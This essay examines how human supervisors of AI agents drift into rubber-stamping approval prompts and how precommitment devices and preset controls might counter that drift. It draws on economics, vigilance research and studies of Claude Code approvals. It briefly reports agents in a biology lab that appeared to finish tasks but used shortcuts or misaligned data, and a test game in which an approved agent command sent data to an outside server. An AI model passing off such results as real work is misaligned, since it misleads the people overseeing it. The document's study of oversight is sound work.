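# Precommitment devices for supervising AI agents when the supervisor is tired

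## Precommitment and the work of supervising an AI agent

Precommitment is the practice of restricting one's own later choices, or making some of them less attractive, to carry out a present plan. Someone who takes only a fixed amount of cash on a night out is precommitting. Economists and game theorists have studied the practice since the 1950s, mainly in people who want to save money, stop smoking or win a negotiation. It also suits the newer work of supervising AI agents, because supervisors get tired. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. Its supervisor is the person responsible for its actions while it works.

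Imagine a developer whose agent is moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. At nine in the morning she lists the steps in order, marks the tables that must not change, and checks the agent's first commands against her list. Before each action that touches the database, the agent's software shows her an approval prompt, which asks her to allow or refuse the action. At ten she refuses a command that would delete a table she hasn't backed up yet. By half past four she has answered ninety prompts, nearly all of them harmless, and she clicks "allow" as soon as each one appears. She no longer checks the commands against her list and could not say what the last one did.

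In the morning this developer practised active direction, meaning she had her own view of what should happen and checked the agent's work against it. By the afternoon she had slipped into passive approval, accepting proposals without forming such a view. Speed alone does not distinguish the two, since a supervisor who knows exactly what should come next can approve it in a second. Drift is the gradual, unchosen change from active direction to passive approval. It is a change in the supervisor, and the agent may be working just as it did in the morning.

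### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but in practice the board answers to the top executives, who often approve their divisions' proposals with little scrutiny. At half past four the developer has all the formal authority she had at nine, because no command runs without her click, but real authority has passed to the agent.

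Aghion and Tirole built a small model of how this happens between a boss and a subordinate. The subordinate looks for a good project and recommends one. The boss can also look into the projects herself, at some cost in effort. With probability E she learns what they are worth and picks her favourite, which brings her a profit of B. With probability 1 − E she learns nothing and takes the subordinate's suggestion. The subordinate has one to offer with probability e, and on average it is worth αB to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests coincide. Her expected gain is

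EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort,

so each small increase in her chance of being informed is worth (1 − αe)B to her, per unit of probability. Put B at 100 and e at 0.9. If the subordinate's interests match hers only loosely, with α at 0.5, informing herself is worth 55. If α is 0.95, it is worth 14.5. A boss with a capable and well-meaning subordinate therefore looks into less, and within the model she is right to. Overload works in the same direction by raising the cost of her effort.

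That result is uncomfortable for anyone who supervises a good agent, because it makes giving up some real authority in exchange for help sensible. The boss in the model chooses how much to find out, and she signs blindly only because that is her best move once she has failed to find out. Drift is different because the developer made no such choice. If anyone had asked her at nine, she would have wanted to read a command that deletes a table at any hour of the day.

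Blind approval in the model also depends on the assumption that the suggestions reaching the boss are never worse for her than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that the result changes if one of the serious candidates would lose her money, because an uninformed boss could then use her formal authority to insist on evidence that rules out that project before she signs. An agent that can write to a live database can propose something much worse than doing nothing, and the theory does not support "approve when in doubt" for actions of that kind.

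### Ulysses and the two origins of the idea

The standard example of precommitment comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses learns that sailors who stop to hear the Sirens never get home. He wants to hear them anyway, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has the men tie him to the ship. Schelling (1980) opened *The intimate contest for self-command* with this passage. The economist Strotz (1955) had already taken the epigraph for *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* from the same story, choosing the lines in which Ulysses tells the crew what to do if he begs for release: "you must tighten and add to my bonds". People tend to remember the rope but forget this instruction, which told the crew in advance to disobey any later order to free him.

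Schelling and Strotz each worked out the idea in the mid-1950s, for different purposes. Schelling was interested in adversaries. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school and then saw it at work during five years on the Marshall Plan and in foreign-aid and military negotiations. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The seller won't believe him if he simply says he will pay no more than that. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he really would refuse it. The buyer gains a bargaining advantage by making it worse for himself to pay more than $16,000. This works only if the seller can see the bet, and Schelling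 noted that the seller could still offer the third party a small sum to call it off.

Strotz treated a person's later self as the only adversary. He asked whether someone who makes the best plan for spending a fixed sum of money over time will stick to it when free to reconsider, even if nothing unexpected happens. He showed that they generally will not. The exception is a person who discounts the future at a constant rate, so that the relative weight of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Anyone who gives extra weight to the near future will revise the plan as each date arrives.

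The reversal is easy to see in a later, simpler version of the mathematics, which multiplies everything in the future, near or far, by an extra factor β. Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics*, a lecture course at MIT, uses β = 2/3 with no other discounting. Suppose that reading through an agent's changes tomorrow will take 9 units of effort and save 12 units of repair work the day after. Today both are in the future, so the effort counts as 6 and the saving as 8, and the developer plans to read the changes. Tomorrow the effort will be in the present and count as the full 9, while the saving will still count as 8, so she will skip the reading.

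Strotz described two ways of living with this. One is precommitment, either irrevocable or by "contriving a penalty" for one's future self. He did this himself by taking his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. The other is what he called consistent planning, which means rejecting the plans one will not follow and choosing the best of the rest. A developer who plans this way gives the agent no task after three o'clock that would need careful reading. Strotz thought precommitment was the better strategy when the future is certain, and he thought it was rare because the future seldom is. People give things up to keep their options open, for good reasons, and every precommitment takes away some of that freedom. A supervisor who forbids an action in the morning loses the same freedom, and by the afternoon that action may turn out to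 be the right one.

### What counts as a commitment device

A commitment device is the concrete arrangement that carries out a precommitment, such as the rope, the bet or the salary in twelve parts. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of the economic research, defines it more narrowly as an arrangement a person enters into that restricts their future choices by making some of them more expensive, perhaps infinitely so. Its main aim must be to help the person carry out plans for their own behaviour when they themselves are the source of the risk that the plans fail. It must also have no strategic purpose towards others. Strotz's salary meets both conditions, but the house buyer's bet in Schelling's example fails the second because its whole purpose is to influence the seller.

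Bryan and colleagues admit that these conditions turn on motive, so whether an arrangement is a commitment device depends on why someone adopts it. A season ticket to the opera is a commitment device for someone trying to become more cultured, but not for a wife who buys it to keep her husband away from the football. A company that denies an AI agent access to its payroll because the agent does not need it is practising ordinary security, and would do so however alert the supervisor was. A developer who removes the agent's power to delete tables because she doubts she will still be reading at half past four has made a commitment device, though the line in the settings file may be identical. Schilbach's lectures distinguish the two by asking whether the person would pay something now to make the later choice more expensive, even with no other benefit in return.

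Bryan and colleagues place devices on a scale from hard to soft. A hard device carries large economic penalties or rewards, and the hardest removes an option altogether. Breaking a soft one brings little beyond discomfort. Their example of a hard device is a savings account in which the saver loses the interest after missing a monthly instalment, and their example of a soft one is a separate account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". For the developer, a note on the monitor that reads "check every delete" would be a soft device, while handing a colleague the only password that permits deletions would be a very hard one. Economists have plenty of theory about hard devices and little about soft ones, even though Bryan and colleagues acknowledge that soft ones seem to be more common.

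Whether people adopt a commitment device depends on how they expect to behave. In the model with β, economists write β̂ for a person's estimate of their own β. Someone with β̂ = β is sophisticated and foresees their lapses exactly. Someone with β̂ = 1 is naive and expects to follow every plan through, so they see no reason to adopt a device. Partially naive people fall between the two. They know they will slip but underestimate how far, so they may choose a device too weak to hold them to the plan, then break the plan and incur the penalty as well.

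An experiment by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch, which Schilbach describes, suggests that the middle group exists. Sixty people had 21 days for a proofreading job. Some were given evenly spaced deadlines, some chose their own, and some had only a final deadline. Those with imposed deadlines did best, those who chose their own came next, and those with only a final deadline did worst. The people who chose their own evidently knew they needed binding deadlines, but they set less effective ones than the experimenters did. With 60 people in three groups, the evidence is modest, but it gives a supervisor reason to doubt the first limit that feels strict enough.

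### A tired supervisor wants the same thing as before

All of these devices concern people who change their minds. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, Schelling (1982) limited his subject to decisions about which a person's preferences at the time of choosing differ from their earlier ones. A traveller who expects to want to watch the late film, and is content with that, makes sure the hotel room has a television. If he wants to stop himself from watching, he asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra for it.

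The developer differs from both travellers because at half past four she still wants what she wanted at nine, which is to have the records moved and the protected tables left untouched. Schelling described people in her condition in a list of reasons why others discount what somebody asks for at a given moment. Some people, he wrote, are their usual selves "with something subtracted". He said of the sleeper who refuses to get up, "It is not a different he, just an incomplete one." He added that the same may be true of a person overtaken by fatigue. On that view, a tired person still has all her preferences but sees them less clearly.

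An interruption at the right moment shows the difference. A smoker asked whether he wants the cigarette in his hand will say yes and mean it, but the developer, made to read the command aloud, will refuse it without anyone having to overrule her.

In practice, tiredness and temptation mix. The tired developer also wants to go home, and may skip the reading because the effort comes now and the benefit comes tomorrow, which is the kind of temptation Strotz described. Some careless approvals surely happen this way. A penalty can change the decision of a tempted developer, who is weighing the effort against the benefit, but not the behavior of one who is too tired to weigh them at all.

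For this reason the scale from hard to soft, though useful, does not tell a supervisor which devices will work when she is tired. A device that she has to remember or choose to use depends on the faculty that has failed. Suppose the developer has promised a colleague $5,000 if she ever approves a destructive command. This is a hard commitment, but it stops her only if she sees what the command would do and thinks of the money before she decides. If she approves the command without seeing what it would do, she loses both the table and the $5,000. (The promise might still do some good at noon, by giving her a reason to stop work early.) The rope on Ulysses' ship did not depend on his judgement, and it would have held him just as well if he had fallen asleep. Similarly, an alarm clock across the room, another of Schelling's examples, rings at the set hour whether or not the sleeper remembers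 setting it.

If-then plans are meant to prevent lapses of this sort. Gollwitzer (1999), in *Implementation Intentions*, distinguished a goal ("I intend to reach x") from a plan ("When situation x arises, I will perform response y"). He reasoned that people who are absorbed, upset or tired miss chances to act because they don't notice them, and that an if-then plan makes them more likely to notice. Bieleke et al. (2018), in *More than planned*, attribute the effect to two processes. The situation named in the "if" part becomes easier to detect, and it becomes strongly linked to the response, which then follows more or less automatically.

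People who plan when and where they will do a task are more likely to do it. In one experiment that Gollwitzer reports, students agreed to write an account of their Christmas Eve within 48 hours. Three quarters of those asked to choose a time and place beforehand did it on time, compared with a third of the others. Such plans also work for people whose self-control is under heavy strain. Hospital patients in withdrawal from opiates had until five in the afternoon to write a short curriculum vitae. Of those who had planned when and where to write it, 80% handed it in. None did in a comparison group that had made an equally specific plan about lunch. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) cite a meta-analysis of 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants, which found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, medium to large by the usual conventions.

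Supervisors can make a plan such as "If the agent tries to delete something, I will stop and read." This takes little effort and may well help, but the cue has to occur and the supervisor has to register it. They need not register it consciously. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) describe an experiment in which people had planned to tell an unfriendly experimenter what they thought of her, and a picture of her, shown too briefly for them to notice, shifted their responses. But a face is distinctive, whereas a dangerous command appears in the same box as the eighty-nine harmless ones before it, and often only somebody who reads and understands the command can tell that it is dangerous. In that case, recognising the cue takes the careful reading that the tired supervisor has stopped doing. The response is also harder to make automatic. Writing at a chosen desk at a chosen hour can start almost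 by itself, but judging whether a deletion is safe takes thought however promptly the supervisor begins. If-then plans should work better with simple cues and simple responses, such as closing the laptop when the clock shows four.

Gollwitzer described his plans metaphorically as "passing the control of one's behavior on to the environment". A supervisor of an AI agent can do this literally, because every action already passes through software that can check for a condition and hold the action back. A preset control is a commitment device of this kind. The supervisor sets a rule before the work starts, and the rule takes effect without any decision by the supervisor at the time. The event or condition that sets it off is its trigger. If the developer had told the software at nine to hold every deletion until the next morning, it would have held the command at half past four without her having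 to notice it.

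## How checking declines over a session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often people let a dangerous command through. In it, 1,053 paid professional testers worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research firm running the sessions recorded whether the tester allowed it. Nothing dangerous ever ran, because only the text changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, which is a catch rate (the share of harmful actions that a person or a device stops) of only 13.6%.

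Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Keeping supervisors fresh would solve only a small part of the problem, because someone who stayed as attentive all day as these testers were in their first few prompts would still miss about five dangerous commands in six.

The starting rate may be low partly because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose, although knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. The decline is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester met one planted command, so the figures of 17% and 5% compare different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. If the testers who got past 50 prompts were mostly fast clickers, some of the decline is a difference between careful and careless people.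 Anthropic also does not give the size of the two groups. If 200 testers met the command late, 5% of them would be ten people. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands, and it published the experiment to explain why that check was becoming the default.

People do much better when they expect trouble. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports the results of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Across about 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats. Players knew to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands they saw, far more than in ordinary work. Their miss rate fell over the first few commands and rose again towards the end, though the game's author suspects that the clock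 running out may have caused the late rise. The difference in performance between the game and Anthropic's experiment is much larger than the decline within either.

### Approvals in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% in March 2026. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a supervisor who makes no mistakes will approve 99.9% of commands. The rise from 93% to 97% could come from a better agent as easily as from worse checking.

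Comparing commands with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are plainly still willing to disagree with the agent. Anthropic takes the gap between this rate and the rejection rate for commands as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. A plan concerns what should be done, which users are likely to have a view on, and it usually comes before the work has tired them. But users can also reject a plan simply because they do not want it, so the two rates do not measure quite the same thing. The rates may also be linked, because someone who has just approved a plan may feel that she has already checked the commands that follow. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

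According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, plans and previews of file changes also give the user the most information, while the prompts that dominate commercial products show a single line of raw command. That line can hide what the command does. The threat that players of the scalex.dev game missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, that script sent data to an outside server. Nearly 65% of players approved it, although the agent's log just above the prompt displayed the script. They missed only about 12% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and traces 31 of them to prompts that showed a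 command without its effect. Some misses that look like inattention would therefore have happened even to an alert supervisor who read the whole prompt.

### When there is more to review

Checking can also decline over months across a whole company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The firm measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

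The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. This is what one would expect if people have a fixed amount of careful attention and approve the rest with little scrutiny.

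AI authorship itself does not seem to have made reviewers more lenient. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and were no less likely to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public GitHub code from 224 organisations and reports that the review rate was a median of 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others. But the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for most of it.

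The share of changes that developers at the firm later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects and incidents. Some of the decline in human review was deliberate rather than drift. The company introduced AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19% to about 84% of pull requests, and late in the period it began approving some changes automatically. The silent approvals are more worrying, because each records a human review that may have involved very little reading.

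### The laboratory record

Psychologists began measuring this kind of decline during the Second World War. In 1943 the British authorities asked Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators on aircraft were missing German submarines. He built a test in which participants watched a pointer move one step per second around a blank white face and reported when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes (Shalev, *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*). In the results he published in 1948, detections dropped steeply in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

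A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes restored performance completely. So did some much smaller events. Waiting for a telephone call hurt one group's performance overall, but the group improved sharply when the call came after an hour with a message encouraging them to try harder. The ringing may have mattered more than the message. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, conclude from Mackworth's work that a noticeable interruption or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but that urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

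On some tasks, performance declines well before half an hour. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which most images appear for 0.8 seconds and about one in ten appears for 1.12 seconds. People asked to pick out the longer ones get worse within three minutes.

Researchers still disagree about why detections fall. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, offers two explanations. The watcher may become less able to tell targets from everything else (a loss of sensitivity), or may demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). Of two teams that applied the theory in 1963, one attributed the decline to the criterion and the other to sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate stress a third possibility, that people go for stretches of time without looking.

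Each of these explanations would lower the catch rate, so telling them apart also requires knowing how often the person refuses harmless commands. Suppose that Anthropic's testers refused 3% of harmless commands early in a session, when they caught 17% of dangerous ones. If they became more reluctant to refuse but could still tell the two apart equally well, they would be refusing only about 0.5% of harmless commands by the time they were catching 5% of dangerous ones, on the theory's usual assumption of bell-shaped distributions. If they had lost the ability to tell them apart, they would have refused harmless commands at least as often as before. Anthropic reports no such figures by stage of session. They would be useful because a penalty for missed commands might make a reluctant supervisor refuse more often but would do little for one who is no longer looking at the screen.

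Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied people who, unlike Mackworth's observers, had a machine to rely on. Forty participants flew a simulated aircraft for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. For some participants the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, and for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed than those whose system varied. People detected failures very well when monitoring was their only task.

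The last result matters for anyone who answers email while an agent works. In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found this kind of complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Three causes that go by the name of fatigue

A tester who met the dangerous command as her sixtieth prompt had been working longer than one who met it as her fifth. She had also seen the same approval box 59 times, always with a harmless command in it. The longer time at work, the repetition and the run of harmless commands could each have lowered her guard. "Approval fatigue", the usual term among people who write about agents, covers all three, but they respond to different remedies.

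| Cause | A break | Fewer prompts | Prompts that vary in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness from time on task | Restores checking | Little effect if the hours stay the same | Little effect |
| Habituation, a weakening response to something repeated | Restores checking in part, after which the decline resumes | Slows the decline | Slows the decline |
| A learned expectation that the agent is right | No effect | Helps if the prompts removed are harmless ones, so that danger makes up more of the rest | No effect |

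Mackworth's half-hour break is good evidence that tiredness contributes to the decline, but tiredness cannot fully explain it, even in his test. Most of the loss comes early, whereas tiredness alone would probably keep lowering performance as the hours passed. Klein and Feltmate also describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Such short interruptions give very little rest, so it seems more likely that they helped by breaking the monotony.

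The best evidence on habituation comes from computer security. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance and colleagues used brain imaging and eye tracking to follow people's responses to repeated warnings over a working week. Responses weakened with repetition and recovered only partly between days. In a three-week field experiment, people heeded permission warnings on their phones less and less, but the drop was much smaller for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Supervisors may well habituate in the same way to approval prompts that always look the same, although varying a prompt's appearance will not help a supervisor who cannot understand the command it shows.

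Expectations are harder to change because they are often accurate. Klein and Feltmate describe a laboratory task from the 1960s in which participants looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. The experimenters varied the share of rows that contained one from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, participants found a larger share of them but also made more false reports. Expectation could also explain much of the difference between the scalex.dev players and Anthropic's testers.

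Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how quickly people become more or less careful in response to what an agent has just done. They asked 36 people to produce six short pieces of Python code with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one piece correctly, one with a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and one with a silent fault that passed them. When the silent fault came straight after the visible failure, participants found and fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct piece came in between, they did so in 1 of 11. The result needs repeating, because those 11 cases came from only six people, and participants who met the silent fault at any point after the visible failure did no better overall than those who met it before. If it holds, a single success can make people less careful again within minutes of a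 failure, which is too fast for tiredness to explain.

The second round of the same experiment is also hard to explain by tiredness alone. Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent faults in the first round and 51.4% in the second, even though they had been working for longer by then. Between the rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. The improvement fits Mackworth's finding about feedback, though practice may also have helped.

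A record of approvals does not show why a given supervisor is checking less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Even when trust does grow, some users evidently keep supervising in a different way, by interrupting the agent instead of approving its actions. According to The Decoder's report on a study that Anthropic released in February 2026, users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions at first and in over 40% as they gain experience, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns, up from 5%.

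Of the three causes, expectation is the most likely to get worse as agents improve. Passi and Singh argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, based on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. A developer who takes a lunch break comes back rested, but she still expects the agent's commands to be fine because nearly all of them were that morning.

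### The dispute over decision fatigue

Some writers on agents offer another explanation, that making decisions uses up the capacity to make more of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, for instance, uses "decision fatigue" to explain why users who would otherwise face hundreds of approval prompts per session turn them off. The evidence for this is much weaker than for the vigilance decrement.

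The most famous evidence that repeated decisions wear people down comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges, whose two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, and returned to about 65% after a break. The paper suggested that repeated rulings wear judges down, so they fall back on the easier answer, which is to refuse.

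Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to win parole, usually came last before a break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern persisted after they accounted for legal representation. Favourable rulings take longer, and in 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that much of the apparent effect could arise if judges avoided starting long cases just before a break. The effect is suspiciously large, and although the judges may have grown tired, it is unclear from the data how much of the pattern fatigue explains.

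The theory behind the idea, called ego depletion, has also done poorly in large tests. It holds that self-control draws on a limited resource that any effortful act uses up. In 2016 Martin Hagger and colleagues published a test by 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, and found an effect close to zero. In 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published a second test, by 36 laboratories with about 3,500 participants, and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, too small to matter in practice. Participants in these experiments worked at the tiring task for only minutes, so the results do not rule out that a full day of decisions has some effect. But they do remove the main reason for assuming that each click on "allow" leaves less self-control for the next decision.

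None of this affects the evidence from Mackworth's clock, which concerns detection and does not depend on any such reserve. If decision fatigue exists, its effect on a supervisor would depend on which answer takes less effort. For a parole judge, the easier answer is refusal, which leaves the prisoner where he is. At an approval prompt, the easier answer is usually "allow", because a supervisor who refuses has to work out what the agent should do instead.

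## Why supervisors do not notice that they have stopped directing

If the developer had noticed at two o'clock that she was no longer comparing commands with her list, she could have resumed or stopped for the day. She did neither because she did not feel herself stop directing, and supervisors may never feel it happen.

To notice that her checking has gradually changed, a supervisor has to remember how she was checking at nine and have enough spare attention to compare that with what she is doing now, while the prompts keep coming. It also helps her to find out when she has let something harmful through, because otherwise careful and careless checking seem to have the same result. This feedback isn't strictly necessary, since she can realise that she has stopped reading without having missed anything. But it can make up for poor memory and limited attention. A developer who discovers that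 she approved the deletion of a database table will start reading the prompts again.

Most of the evidence on these points comes from people in other situations, such as being short of sleep or reading Tolstoy, so it applies only partly to supervising agents.

### Remembering how one used to check

In 2003 Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published an experiment with 48 healthy adults. They randomly assigned 35 to four, six or eight hours in bed for 14 nights, and kept the other 13 awake for three nights. Every two hours of the waking day, participants took a ten-minute test in which any reaction slower than half a second counted as a lapse. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026), a summary by a scheduling company, reports that the eight-hour group barely changed. After two weeks, people with six hours in bed lapsed about as often as people who had missed one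 whole night, and people with four hours about as often as those who had missed two.

Participants also rated how sleepy they felt. Among those on short nights, the ratings rose at first and then nearly levelled off, while lapses kept accumulating almost linearly. Over the 14 nights, the ratings changed by only about one point on a seven-point scale. The four-hour and six-hour groups gave similar ratings even though the four-hour group performed worse. Perhaps people judge their tiredness against how they have felt lately, and by the second week these participants had felt tired for days.

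The participants who slept too little each night knew they were tired, but seem not to have known that they were still getting worse. Those who had no sleep at all reported steadily rising sleepiness, by more than two points in three days, so severe tiredness that comes on fast is easier to feel. The short nights also continued for two weeks, much longer than a working afternoon. The result therefore applies less to a developer who tires during one working day than to one who has slept six hours a night all month. She may already be impaired when she starts work in the morning, and then judge the rest of the day against that morning.

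There is also some doubt about how long the decline continues. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) reports on 66 volunteers who spent three, five, seven or nine hours in bed each night for a week. The three-hour group got steadily worse, but the five-hour and seven-hour groups slowed at first and then seemed to stabilize at a lower level. If performance does level off in people who are moderately short of sleep, a feeling of tiredness that also levels off is less misleading than Van Dongen's results suggest.

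People can also lose track of what they decided, even within seconds. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographed faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. Participants then explained their choice while looking at the photograph, but on three of the pairs the experimenter had used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. They noticed the swap immediately only 13% of the time, and at most 26% of the time if suspicions voiced later are included. Otherwise they explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down, and some praised features that only the substituted face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness. It also affects moral opinions, which people presumably care about more. In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed two answers in a survey of moral views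 that 160 people had just filled in, and 69% missed at least one of the reversals.

Unlike the participants, the developer can look at her written list, and nobody is deliberately tricking her. But an agent's work often departs a little from what its supervisor asked for, and these experiments suggest that she may accept the altered version as what she wanted. They also suggest that her explanation of an approval is poor evidence that she thought about it beforehand. If a colleague asks why she allowed a command, she may come up with a good reason on the spot and sincerely believe she had it in mind when she approved the command.

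She may also forget which ideas were hers. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), Tim Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and write them out, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, participants were worse at saying whether AI had been involved if they had used it, and worst if they had used it for only the idea or only the writing. Supervising an agent also mixes human and AI work, but a session lasts hours rather than a week, and misremembering where a text came from is different from misjudging how carefully one is checking. If a supervisor comes to remember the agent's plan as her own, she will find that the agent's work meets her standard because the agent supplied that standard.

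### Having attention to spare

Even if the developer remembered nine o'clock perfectly, they would have to stop and make the comparison. *A primer on meta-awareness of mind wandering in schizotypy and schizophrenia* (2025) explains the distinction researchers make between tuning out, in which people know that their thoughts have left the task, and zoning out, in which they do not. Zoning out is hard to measure because people cannot report it while it is happening. Researchers usually have participants press a key whenever they notice their minds wandering, and also interrupt them at unpredictable moments to ask whether their minds were elsewhere. Participants who say yes when interrupted had probably not noticed that lapse themselves.

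*Lost in the Sauce* (Sayette, Reichle and Schooler, 2009) used this method and found that alcohol made readers' minds wander more and made them less likely to notice. In the study, 54 men read the opening chapters of *War and Peace* on a screen for up to half an hour. Half had drunk vodka and cranberry juice, and half had drunk a placebo made to pass for it. When interrupted, the placebo group were zoning out 12% of the time and the drinkers 25%. The placebo group caught themselves zoning out 1.48 times each. If the drinkers had been as good at noticing their lapses, they would have caught themselves about twice as often, or roughly 3.1 times each, but they did so only 1.24 times.

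The developer is presumably sober, so the figures do not apply to her. The experiment is still relevant because a single cause impaired both the reading and the monitoring of the reading, and lack of sleep may do the same. *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss*, by Boardman, Cross and colleagues, reports two studies, covering total and partial sleep loss, in which tired people were less aware of their own mistakes.

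People do catch some of their lapses. *Mind-blanking* (2013) compares earlier experiments in which participants caught themselves 1.5 to nearly 2 times for every lapse that an interruption caught. This ratio doesn't show that people catch most of their lapses, because they can catch themselves at any moment, whereas the interruptions come only every few minutes. The placebo group in *Lost in the Sauce* had a ratio of almost 2 to 1 but was zoning out without noticing at 12% of the interruptions, which amounts to nearly three minutes over 24 minutes of reading.

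Awareness seems to be higher in everyday life. For *Mind Wandering in Chinese Daily Lives* (2012), people answered questions at intervals during ordinary days. In 60% of the samples, they said they had already noticed that their minds were wandering, though being asked may have made some of them think they had. More than half of those who had noticed were willing to let it continue. Likewise, a supervisor may notice that she is skimming and carry on anyway.

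Drift may be harder to notice than a wandering mind. Someone who has been thinking about dinner while reading feels a jolt when her attention returns to the page. The developer can look at every prompt and think only about the migration, yet still have no view of what the next command should be. Because her attention never left the task, she doesn't feel that jolt.

### Finding out about mistakes

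The developer seldom gets feedback, because nearly every command she fails to read is harmless. When something does go wrong, the error may not be visible. Passi and Singh describe agents in a biology laboratory that appeared to complete scientific tasks, until researchers looked more closely and found that the results came from a shortcut or misaligned data.

*Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) tested the effect of regular feedback. Students pressed a key whenever a zero flashed up among similar-looking letters. After every 90 characters, they all had a ten-second pause, during which half of them saw their score. In a nine-minute version with 595 students, those without scores became markedly worse at telling zeros from letters, while those with scores did about as well at the end as at the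 start. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, both groups declined, but the group with scores declined much less.

Robison and colleagues suggest that people's performance may slip without their realising it, and that seeing a score helps them notice. This would fit the argument well, but two results count against it. A third experiment, with 281 students at another university, found no benefit from scores. Earlier researchers had also found that false scores, unrelated to performance, can help. People cannot learn from a false score that they are slipping, so some of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps extra effort.

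### Confidence when the AI is wrong

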